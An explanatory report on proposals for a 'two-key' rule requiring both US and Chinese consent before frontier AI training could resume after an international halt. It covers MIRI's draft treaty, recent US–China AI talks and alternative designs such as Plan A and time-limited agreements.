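# Requiring both US and Chinese consent to resume frontier AI training

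## What a two-key rule would decide, and where US–China talks stand

Under a proposed two-key rule, or dual-key consent, training of the most advanced AI models could resume after an international halt only if the United States and China both approved. Neither the rule nor the halt exists. The idea appears in several proposals for stopping AI development, including a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California. That agreement would put an Executive Council in charge of limits on training, with the United States and China as its first members.

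### Training, limits and resumption

Developers train an AI model by running large amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting its parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. Frontier training means training models at or beyond the most capable level reached so far. That level keeps rising, so a run that counted as frontier training in 2023 would not count in 2026.

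Nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists. Proposals for a halt therefore tend to limit the amount of computation that goes into training, which governments can estimate in advance. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. For the usual kind of language model, a standard approximation gives the total:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

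C is the number of FLOP, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each piece of text, and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

This is a total number of operations, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second would finish the run in about 17 days. FLOP is an attractive unit for a treaty because an inspector who knows how many chips a data centre holds, how fast they are and how long they ran can work out the largest training run that could have taken place there.

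Training compute is only a rough measure of danger. Better algorithms and data produce more capable models from the same number of FLOP, so a fixed limit would allow stronger models each year. Developers can also improve a finished model with comparatively little further training, or by letting it compute for longer when it answers. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, already includes a compute threshold. A general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act places extra duties on developers who cross its threshold, whereas a halt would forbid them from crossing it.

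A halt is an internationally agreed stop on training above a set limit. Training below the limit and the use of existing models could continue unless the agreement restricted them separately. Resumption is any decision that permits training the halt had forbidden. Governments might approve one run by one developer in a closely inspected data centre, or they might raise the limit for the whole world. These decisions carry very different risks, but a two-key rule in its simplest form requires both US and Chinese approval for each.

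### Starting a halt, lifting it and failing to agree

Three questions are easy to confuse: who may start a halt, who may lift it, and what happens when the governments that can lift it disagree.

A two-key rule covers only how a halt is lifted. Training could resume only if the governments of the United States and China, the key-holders, both approved. The rule is compatible with almost any way of starting a halt. Dozens of states might sign a treaty, or the United States and China might agree between themselves and press others to follow. Whoever starts the halt need not be the one to lift it. A treaty with fifty members could leave that decision to two of them, and two states that began a halt alone could hand it to a scientific panel or a United Nations body.

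The effect of requiring both governments to agree depends on the default, which is what happens if they don't. If the halt has no end date and resuming training needs both approvals, either government can prolong the halt indefinitely by withholding its approval. If the halt instead expires after two years unless both governments renew it, either one can let it end by refusing to renew.

Requiring two approvals before an action is also different from letting either party veto it. A refusal blocks the action under both rules, but only the two-approval rule blocks it when a government gives no answer. A government might not answer because its agencies are divided or because it is holding out for a concession on something else.

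| Rule for resumption | Both approve | One approves, the other does not answer | One approves, the other refuses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both must approve (two-key rule) | Training resumes | Halt continues | Halt continues |
| Either may object within a set period | Training resumes | Training resumes when the period ends | Halt continues |
| Either may lift the halt alone | Training resumes | Training resumes | Training resumes |

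If a halt expires unless both governments renew it, either government can end it alone by declining to renew, even though the rule would be worded as a joint decision.

A power to stop a training run can apply after the run has begun, whereas a requirement for approval may have no further effect once both governments have approved. This difference matters more for AI than for most two-key systems, because a large training run lasts weeks or months. A government could approve a run and then be alarmed by results halfway through. Unless the agreement added a right to stop, the two original approvals would still allow the run to finish.

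### Where the two keys come from

The phrase "dual key" comes from the control of nuclear weapons. Between 1958 and 1963, Britain's Royal Air Force operated 60 American Thor missiles, which could carry a nuclear warhead about 2,400 kilometres from bases in England. US law barred the government from giving another state custody of its warheads, so Americans kept custody, and the two governments agreed to decide jointly on any launch. A British officer's key started the launch and an American officer's key armed the warhead, so the British crew alone could have launched only a missile with an unarmed warhead.

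Military forces also use a two-person rule, in which two officers of the same government must act together. This guards against a single rogue or mistaken officer. The Thor keys instead gave a second state a say.

The Thor missiles are an imperfect comparison for AI. Britain and the United States were allies, and each had other nuclear weapons it could use without asking the other, so the keys governed only 60 missiles. A two-key rule for AI would bind two rivals and cover all training above the limit, including in countries that hold no key. The Thor keys also operated physical locks, whereas a government's approval under a treaty is a decision on paper. Withholding that approval has no effect unless inspectors, police or the chips themselves can stop a developer from training without it.

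Proposals name these two governments because most frontier developers are in the United States (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) or China (such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba). The best Chinese models trail the American ones by some months. A government can order a company on its own territory to stop, and it can send inspectors into the company's data centres. If either country stayed out of a halt, so would several of the world's strongest developers. These are practical reasons, and they leave open whether the two governments have any right to decide for everyone else.

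### Official talks, 2024–2026

The US and Chinese governments have not agreed in official talks to halt training or to share the power to lift a halt. Those talks have so far dealt with more modest matters.

US and Chinese officials first met for intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, during Joe Biden's presidency. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions on technology, and the two sides issued no joint statement. No second round followed before Biden left office. But in November 2024, Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This shared principle was narrow, since each president spoke for his own nuclear command and neither government gained any power to inspect or overrule the other.

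President Donald Trump and Xi then met three times in 2026. After their Beijing summit in May, the governments set up a Board of Trade to negotiate tariff cuts. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, attributes an agreement to improve communication on AI risks to both the May and September summits, but the specific arrangements date from September.

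Those arrangements grew partly out of trade negotiations. On 24 September a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI during the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). It was the first AI dialogue under that mechanism, but the two sides had met on AI in Geneva two years earlier. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had used the meetings before the summit to work on a channel for AI incidents.

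The Washington summit ended on 25 September with agreement on that channel and on a continuing dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while China's State Council put it "in November 2026". The White House also called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese text kept the term AI. Super intelligence is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, so the title does not mean that the two governments agreed to discuss machines that outperform humans at everything.

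Some people compared the incident channel to the Cold War hotline. Berkowitz noted that nobody had specified which incidents would warrant its use or what each side would have to tell the other. Even if those details were settled, the channel would carry warnings after something had gone wrong, whereas a two-key rule would require each side to decide whether to approve a training run before it began.

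Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) quotes US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer as confirming that there were "no specific new AI developments". The two sides did agree to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, and analysts quoted in Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree* (2026) thought such working-level steps were worthwhile even without a breakthrough.

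When a reporter asked on 28 September whether China's dialogue with the United States would be a sufficient framework for global AI governance, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel and was also willing to keep talking to Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). A two-key rule would fit awkwardly with that position because it would leave the decision to resume training to the two governments.

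Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account of China's state broadcaster, gave the fullest description of what the November session might cover in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. People involved on the Chinese side told it that time had been very short in September and that the governments planned to take up specifics in November. It expected them to work on a common scale for classifying AI risks, and on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should follow if a government failed to report one. It also wanted more countries to have a voice. According to the piece, the two governments had yet to agree on what counts as a "major risk" or a serious loss of control. They would need some such agreement before they could jointly judge whether a training run was safe enough to approve.

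Describing the American aims in a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, The Straits Times reported. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) adds that the dialogue carried no commitment to slow AI development. Testing before release also comes too late to halt training, which the developer has finished by then.

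Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep AI under human control, and Trump named "super intelligence" as an area for more cooperation, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump spoke the same day against global regulation that could constrain AI.

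BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) goes further than other accounts, reporting that the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Xinhua's detailed summary of the meeting mentions no such agreement, and it would be odd for Chinese state media to leave out a new AI accord. The claim is best treated as unconfirmed. Even if it is true, the content of the guardrails is unknown.

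It is also unclear whether the November dialogue ever met. In early October the Chinese foreign ministry would not give a date and referred the question to the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. On 17 November the talks had yet to take place, and officials had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, a caption in Gilad Abiri's opinion article for Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the session as due that month. No announcement or result of a session had surfaced by 5 December. Officials may have met quietly, or the date may have slipped. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

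## The draft treaty that gives Washington and Beijing a veto each

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has published the fullest text of a two-key rule. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen draft articles with a commentary on each. The agreement is meant to stop progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. They don't expect governments to sign the text soon, and they offer its numbers as guesses for negotiators to revise.

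### Why two governments

Scher and colleagues think a halt would fail without both countries. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Their draft therefore has the two governments lead a coalition that other states can join.

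That explains why both countries must take part, but not why each should have a veto, since a treaty can depend on a country's membership and still leave later decisions to a majority vote. Scher and colleagues limit the veto to a few governments so that the coalition can change its rules quickly as AI changes. They require those governments to agree because this makes it harder to loosen the rules under short-term pressure.

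These aims conflict, and the balance between them depends on the size of the Executive Council. Suppose each member has a 0.8 probability of supporting a given change, independently of the others. A council of two would then pass the change 64% of the time, and a council of five only 33% of the time. Real governments influence one another, so the figures show only the direction of the effect. Scher and colleagues expect that the Council may admit other states with significant power or leverage over AI. Each new member would add another veto and make the Council somewhat slower. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft describes the membership as "initially and perhaps ultimately" the United States and China.

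### The Council, the training limits and amendments

Article III sets up the Executive Council and the Coalition Technical Body. The Council determines policy, adopts the budget and appoints the Technical Body's Director-General. The Technical Body coordinates the monitoring of chips and training and proposes changes to the limits. All the Council's "proactive" decisions need consensus, and a proposal fails if the members can't agree. A single member can also veto the Technical Body's decisions. The Council may invite other states to join its debates, but they get no vote.

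The Director-General serves a four-year term, renewable once. Either government can block a candidate, and dismissing a sitting Director-General requires the agreement of both. The Director-General can change the training limits immediately when waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

Article IV sets the limits themselves:

| Size of training run | Rule |
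| --- | --- |
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Report to the Technical Body, and written approval from US and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden unless the Technical Body grants an exemption |

A separate ban covers further training of models that existed before the agreement, if it takes more than 10²³ FLOP.

The main limit is lower than the level developers had already reached when Scher and colleagues wrote, so the halt would push new training back to a smaller scale. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities, and because better algorithms will get more out of each FLOP.

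In the middle band, the developer's government must give the Technical Body the training code, supervised access to the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. US and Chinese inspectors then check on site that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. Either country's inspectors can refuse or demand changes, and training can't start until both have approved in writing.

This requirement applies in every member state, so a Japanese company training a mid-sized model in Osaka would need both an American and a Chinese signature. The clause names the two countries, whereas Article III gives a veto to every member of the Council. If India joined the Council, it would gain a veto over the Technical Body, but its inspectors would have no say over individual training runs.

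Article XIV covers amendments, which include any fundamental change to an article's purpose or to how the coalition governs itself. The Council proposes an amendment and sends it to every member state with an explanation. The amendment takes effect as soon as the Council's members agree. Other states may recommend amendments, but the Council does not have to adopt them. Scher and colleagues' commentary describes such revisions as needing "substantial support from the parties", but the article as drafted requires the support of only two parties.

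### A request to train at 10²⁵ FLOP

Suppose a laboratory asks to train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the limit. That is enough to train about 170 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. MIRI counts about 30 models that had passed this size by 2025, beginning with OpenAI's GPT-4. The halt would still forbid this one, so allowing it would count as resuming frontier training.

The laboratory would struggle to do the work in secret. Under Article V, member states must move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips into declared and monitored sites. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP under favourable assumptions, so the laboratory's run would take twenty years on the same chips. It would take about 23 days on 5,000 H100s, but a cluster that large would have to be in a monitored site.

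There are three ways to get permission.

The Technical Body may authorise runs above the limit for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and for others that the Director-General deems safe. A laboratory that wanted to train a general-purpose chatbot would have to persuade the Director-General that the project was safe, and the draft contains no test for that. If the Director-General agreed, neither government would have to vote for the exemption, though either could veto it.

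The laboratory might need the inspectors' signatures as well. Article IV requires them for runs above 10²² FLOP. Read literally, that includes an exempted run of 10²⁵ FLOP. But the clause on exemptions places these larger runs under the Technical Body's oversight, with no mention of the inspectors, and in the body of their report, Scher and colleagues describe the approval procedure as one for runs between the two thresholds. Either reading is possible. Both governments must say yes if the signatures are necessary, but otherwise an international official can approve the run as long as neither government objects.

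The Technical Body could propose raising the ban's threshold from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP for everyone. To support the proposal, it could use tests of models trained under the existing threshold, which Article XIII allows it to require. Those tests would show whether these smaller models had become more capable than expected, but they would provide much less evidence about a model trained with ten times the compute.

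The new limit would put the laboratory's run in the middle band, where inspectors from both countries would have to approve it in writing. Either government could therefore let the limit rise and still refuse every run above the old one. Developers would have to ask Washington and Beijing before each run at the new size unless the Council also lifted the 10²² monitoring level or changed the approval clause.

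The Council could **amend Article IV** to permit this run or to replace the ban with another system. This would require the consent of both governments and no one else. They could use the same amendment to drop the requirement for inspectors' approval, so this is the only route that could remove every other obstacle at once.

| Route | Technical Body | United States and China | If one government doesn't answer |
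| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exemption | Must authorise it | Either can veto it; both may also have to sign for the run | The run goes ahead, unless it needs signatures |
| Higher limit | Must propose it | Both must approve it, or neither must veto it (unclear); both then sign for each run | The limit may rise, but the run can't start |
| Amendment | No formal role | Both must agree | The amendment probably fails |

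### When a government stays silent

The uncertain entries in the table come mostly from two rules in Article III. The Council's "proactive" decisions need consensus, while the Technical Body's decisions can be vetoed. Scher and colleagues don't define "proactive", and a higher training limit could fall under either rule. If it's a Council decision, a government that doesn't answer keeps the old limit in place. If it's a Technical Body decision, the new limit takes effect until somebody vetoes it.

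The commentaries leave unclear whether a threshold change needs both governments' approval or takes effect unless one vetoes it. Scher and colleagues write that the agreement resists pressure to relax its thresholds because the Council must reach consensus to change them, which suggests that both governments must vote yes. In its summary, MIRI has the Technical Body updating the thresholds as needed, subject to the Council's veto. The veto has no deadline, so if changes take effect without prior approval, a developer might start training under a new limit and learn weeks later that one government had rejected it.

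Even "consensus" doesn't settle the matter, because diplomats often use the word to mean that nobody objected. Under the World Trade Organization's founding agreement, for instance, a decision has consensus if no member present at the meeting formally objects. By that standard, an American delegate who said nothing at a Council meeting would have consented. The draft also sets no minimum attendance, so a government's absence might not prevent a consensus.

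The inspectors' approval doesn't have this ambiguity, because it must be explicit and in writing. If they don't respond, the run can't go ahead. The draft clearly sets a two-key rule for training in the middle band, but for decisions about the limits it may only give each government a right to object. An impatient Director-General would have good reason to read it that way.

Negotiators could fix this with a sentence or two, but they would first have to decide which error they would rather risk. A safe project could stall for years because one government never answers, or a limit could rise before a government has finished its safety review.

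### Vetoes over stricter limits

The same vetoes can prevent the coalition from tightening the rules. Suppose the Technical Body finds that a new technique makes models trained at 10²⁴ FLOP dangerous. The Director-General could lower the limit to 10²³ at once, but the old limit would return after thirty days unless both governments approved the change.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the FLOP needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match a present-day run of 10²⁵ after a little over two years, and the laboratory in the example could get its model by waiting. The draft restricts research into better algorithms to slow this progress. If algorithms kept improving despite the restrictions, the coalition would need to lower the limit repeatedly, with both governments' consent each time.

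A veto could also block an order to pause a training run already under way. If monitoring reveals worrying abilities or behaviour in a run that both governments have approved, the Technical Body can pause it until it considers the run safe to continue. But each Council member can veto the Technical Body's decisions, and Article III makes no exception for orders to pause. Read literally, this means the government whose own company was training the model could overrule the order. Scher and colleagues may not have intended this, and an exception for safety orders would remove the problem without changing the two-key rule.

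### An earlier draft with fifteen votes

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The book's website carries an earlier version of the agreement, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Both versions set the same training limits, at 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP, but their decision rules are completely different.

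The earlier version has a fifteen-member Executive Council. The permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) hold five seats, and a conference of all member states elects the other ten. Each council member has one vote, and none has a veto. To change the training limit, the council first spends up to 24 hours seeking consensus, then decides by a majority of those present and voting. A quorum is ten members. If only ten attended and all voted, six could raise the worldwide limit even if Washington and Beijing both voted against it.

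The laboratory requesting 10²⁵ FLOP would need a two-thirds majority for an exemption, or ten of the council's fifteen members. An amendment would be far harder. A third of all member states would have to support considering it, and then all of them would have to accept it. If the council recommends the amendment, it instead passes unless a state rejects it within 90 days. Either way, any member state could veto an amendment, though no state would have a veto over the training limits.

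The rule for when the agency did not respond was also clearer. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer had approval if the international agency did not respond within 30 days. The agency could extend that period as often as it liked, but only by giving notice. The November draft required the two inspectors' written approval instead, so a lack of response no longer counted as approval.

That draft also shifted much of the checking from an international agency to the two governments. Scher and colleagues say they centralised only what they had to, so that each power could check the other's compliance for itself while giving up as little autonomy as possible. This makes the text more acceptable to Washington and Beijing, but it leaves every other state without a vote. Supporting a halt doesn't require giving each power a veto. The book's draft responds to the same fears about superintelligence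 and sets the same limits on training, but it leaves the decision to a vote that both powers could lose.

### What would have to be true before training resumed

Scher and colleagues suggest that before the coalition lifts its restrictions, the world should have a strong research field in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. The field should have been solving problems for years, and there should be an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence. Their suggestions also include strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. World leaders might add requirements on unemployment, the concentration of power or international stability.

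All this appears in the explanatory part of the report, where Scher and colleagues introduce the list with the word "may". The fifteen articles contain no such list. The agreement has no end date, and no official is responsible for certifying that the conditions hold. The two governments could therefore approve a higher limit before any of the conditions were met. Either government could also keep refusing after all of them were met, without breaking any rule or giving a reason. A member state can leave the agreement on twelve months' notice, but its departure would not oblige the others to resume training.

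A binding list would need much more precise wording, and conditions that are easier to pin down can be less accurate guides to the danger. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, rates possible conditions by how accurately they track the danger and how easily governments could verify them, among other criteria. Progress in safety research and in society's readiness scores high for accuracy but only medium for verifiability. The scores are reversed for the creation of a global AI project, because everyone could see whether the project existed, but its existence wouldn't show that it knew how to build superintelligence safely.

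Expert consensus is difficult to use as a test because it is hard to choose what to ask the experts. Finke considers asking a council of experts how likely human extinction would be over 25 years with the agreement and without it. A government might accept the council's estimate and still disagree about what to do, because it cared more about mass unemployment or was willing to take a larger risk. The council could instead judge whether researchers had solved a list of technical problems. That would be easier to settle, but solving the listed problems might not be enough to make AI safe.

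Controls on misuse look more measurable, since testers can attack a model and count how often it produces harmful output. In one test that Finke describes, testers worked for a combined 3,000 hours and none defeated the model's safeguards on all ten cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. The safeguards would have met a treaty condition based on the first result.

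Companies with a commercial interest in resuming would also try to meet the wording of any condition but not its purpose, as Finke points out, while opponents of AI might try to keep it from being met. Leaving the decision to governments' judgement avoids some of this gaming, but it also lets a government refuse for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a rival's lead in AI or a quarrel over tariffs. An intermediate arrangement, which the draft does not include, would keep both vetoes but require a government that used one to name the condition it considered unmet. The other government and the laboratory would then know what evidence to provide.

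### The objection that the plan has no exit

Some people who would rather slow AI development than stop it object that MIRI's plan has no exit, because it describes in great detail how to begin a halt but gives little detail on how to end one. The report's appendix on implementation supports this objection. It describes six stages, beginning with joint declarations and exchanges of information. The fifth is to solve the problems that make superintelligence dangerous. The sixth, the safe introduction of superintelligence, is described in a single sentence, which states that the world implements the solutions it has found and keeps its safety mechanisms running.

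Defenders reply that the agreement creates a body with the power to change the rules. Once researchers can make a credible case that a particular system is safe, that body can examine it and let training proceed. They argue that any more detailed plan written now would be guesswork, and that the people who make the decision will know far more about AI than anyone does today.

Precedent supports the defenders. Finke surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement, and found none with criteria for ending the whole treaty because it had achieved its purpose. They mostly deal with a state that wants to leave early. But a treaty against biological weapons can last for ever without anyone regretting it, whereas Scher and colleagues want superintelligence eventually, once it is safe. How the halt ends therefore matters more to their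 plan than it did to most of those treaties.

The reply also describes the procedure better than it describes who decides. The three routes in the 10²⁵ FLOP example are real ways out that the coalition could use without renegotiating the agreement. But "international body" suggests a panel that weighs the evidence and reaches a verdict. Under the November draft, a safety case would have to satisfy two rival governments, neither of which has to give reasons or meet a deadline. The earlier draft's council of fifteen fits the defenders' description better.

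A deeper form of the objection is that a strict ban on training, together with limits on AI research, might slow the safety research needed to lift the ban and so prolong the danger that justified it. Critics argue that safety researchers learn most from experiments on capable models and could use such models as assistants. Scher and colleagues call relying on such help an irresponsible gamble. They doubt that early human-level systems could solve alignment quickly. More capable systems would have a better chance, but building them would increase the risk that the halt exists to prevent.

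Exemptions could partly close this gap, since the draft lists safety evaluations as a permissible reason to exceed the limit. A research team could show that its experiment needed a larger model and ask for permission to train one in a closely monitored facility. How often such requests should be approved depends on whether developers can control the model while they study it, and the two camps disagree about that. The November draft leaves each decision to the Director-General, subject to a veto by either Washington or Beijing.

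## Other designs for joint control: managed slowdown, time limits and hardware keys

MIRI's draft stops frontier training until the US and Chinese governments agree to restart any of it. The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, would rather have both governments keep training going at a pace they can follow. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a year-by-year scenario in which US and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this course, which it calls Plan A, but does not predict it. The scenario's individual authors give Plan A a 3–15% chance of happening, according to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*.

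### Plan A's two pauses

Plan A is mostly a slowdown, but it includes two complete halts. In 2029 developers stop training for about six months while the two governments set up monitoring. Training then resumes under a ceiling on capabilities. Both countries raise the ceiling at the same time and at the same rate, according to *Introducing Plan A*, an unofficial account by a writer who contributed to the scenario.

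The second stop comes when AI systems match top human experts in roughly every profession. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, places this in the mid-2030s in its summary but in the late 2030s in the conversation. Researchers then use huge numbers of these systems to work on alignment, and developers continue towards superintelligence once that work succeeds.

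So somebody has to decide twice whether to resume training. The first decision has a fairly concrete test, because inspectors can check whether the monitoring equipment works. The second depends on judging whether researchers have solved alignment, and the pause can continue indefinitely if they haven't.

Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek still train the models, but only in declared data centres that auditors from the rival country may inspect. Centres that serve customers keep users' queries private, while those that train models publish their activity logs as the work proceeds, along with the architectures and training methods, but not the finished models' parameters. A Chinese engineer could read how an American company was training its next model during the run. Under MIRI's draft, by contrast, the training code goes only to the Technical Body and the inspectors.

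Kokotajlo's group prefers this to a long halt mainly because it doubts that a long halt would last. *Introducing Plan A* points to New START, the US–Russian nuclear arms treaty, which broke down over Ukraine in 2023 and expired in 2026. A secret project with a small stock of hidden chips might also catch up after a decade or so, and better chips and algorithms could eventually allow a university laboratory to do dangerous training. But Friedman reports that the group also sees about a 48% chance of the Plan A agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

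### Who decides under Plan A

Each government regulates its own companies, and no vote determines whether training continues. The agreement mainly lets everyone see what the others allow. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says the group does not want a central planner for AI, though it expects American and Chinese regulators to coordinate bans on "egregiously dangerous" research.

Other countries join within a year or two, forming what the scenario calls the Consortium. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the plan as recommending a deal between "all major world powers". It is unclear how much say these countries would have. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes the Consortium as deciding which algorithms are too dangerous to use. But *Introducing Plan A* describes the other members as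 close to non-voting observers. Kokotajlo admits in the interview that his group "sort of" handwaves over how much power each country ends up with.

The scenario does work through one dispute, in a passage that the critical review *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes. In 2031 a Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, which would let an AI system pick up new abilities after its release, so the pre-release tests developers rely on would no longer show what the system could do. Chinese regulators think the research is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The US president phones Xi Jinping, they "bargain and threaten", and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. More generally, governments end up banning whatever most nations consider unsafe, with each nation's opinion "weighted by bargaining clout".

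The arrangement does not oblige Xi to agree. Discussing the same example with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo said the US could respond to a refusal with tariffs or export controls, or keep China out of the next Olympics. As a last resort, it could destroy China's newer data centres, and China would then presumably destroy America's. If the US found the research worrying, but not enough to justify going that far, the Chinese company would continue it.

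A split therefore leaves training running, whereas a two-key rule would stop it. Kokotajlo prefers this because he doesn't want companies confined to the kind of AI development that the US or Chinese government approves of. He also wants destroying data centres to be so expensive that nobody threatens it over a trade quarrel.

The expense also sets how dangerous a project must look before a rival will stop it by force. In a simple model, a government carries out the threat only if

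p × L > C

where p is the probability it gives to a catastrophe if training continues, L is the loss from that catastrophe, and C is what the government loses when its own data centres go too. If a catastrophe would be 20 times as bad as losing the data centres, the government acts once it puts the risk above 5%. Suppose the economy then comes to depend on AI so heavily that C doubles while L stays the same. The government now tolerates any risk up to 10%. Kokotajlo expects the cost to grow in just this way as AI takes over more of the economy, so each country's power to object would weaken over the years, and it would be weakest when the question was whether to build superintelligence.

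Kokotajlo describes how one government could end the pause for everyone. In his scenario, a new American president is enthusiastic about AI, researchers have made real progress on alignment, and US companies announce that they can now reach superintelligence safely. China, Russia and Europe are less convinced, but they aren't frightened enough to wreck their own economies. The United States goes ahead, and the others hope for the best. Kokotajlo still considers this much better than the present race, because the world would have had several years to study the systems and criticise the companies' arguments.

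*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes, and so leaves out the main purpose of an agreement. States sign agreements to narrow the range of outcomes that raw power would otherwise decide, as with the World Trade Organization's dispute procedures. Officials in either capital would hesitate to put their economy at a rival's mercy without knowing how the two sides would settle a disagreement before it came to destruction. The review suggests the gap may not be an oversight, because a procedure that suits Washington will tend not to suit Beijing, and neither will want to give a third country the deciding vote.

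Kokotajlo replied that his group had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one. He thinks mutual visibility improves on the status quo even without a better procedure, and he is probably right, since governments that can read the same training logs at least argue about the same facts. But visibility doesn't settle who may end a pause. A modest change to Plan A could settle this by keeping the capability ceiling in place until both governments agreed in writing to raise it. This would add a two-key rule to Plan A's audits, but it would remove a government's freedom to proceed over its rival's objections, which Kokotajlo deliberately left in.

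### An agreement that expires

Finke would put the time limit on the restrictions themselves. He starts from a cap on training compute like MIRI's, with China and the members of NATO as signatories. He assumes that no signatory can physically stop another from training, so they are bound mostly by concern for their reputations. He uses the term "relaxation condition" for anything that has to be true before the signatories raise the cap.

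Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria. *Accuracy* is how well a condition tracks the danger. *Verifiability* requires evidence that all the signatories trust. *Preservation of sovereignty* means leaving each state a plausible way out if its view of the risks changes. Finke thinks a state without a way out is more likely to cheat. *Precedent* is whether similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

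He ranks them in that order of importance, except that sovereignty comes before verifiability. The ranking depends on the assumption that the signatories fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s and also expect large economic gains from it. States with both beliefs would care most about accuracy, because an inaccurate condition could release something catastrophic or lock away something valuable.

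His ratings are as follows, with the most important criterion on the left:

| Condition for raising the limit | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single worldwide AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| No condition at all | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
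| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Leaving the conditions to be specified later | N/A | High | N/A | Medium |

These are one researcher's judgements, and they aren't perfectly consistent. Finke rates the precedent for having no condition as low in his text but medium in his table. "Preparedness" covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with effects of AI such as cyberattacks or mass unemployment. It is the only condition that scores high for accuracy, but no earlier treaty is much of a model for it.

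Requiring a run of years without incidents before training resumes would be easy to check, but a good record would be little evidence of how stronger models would behave, because the models in use during a halt would be the older, weaker ones. Someone who wanted the halt to continue could also cause an incident on purpose.

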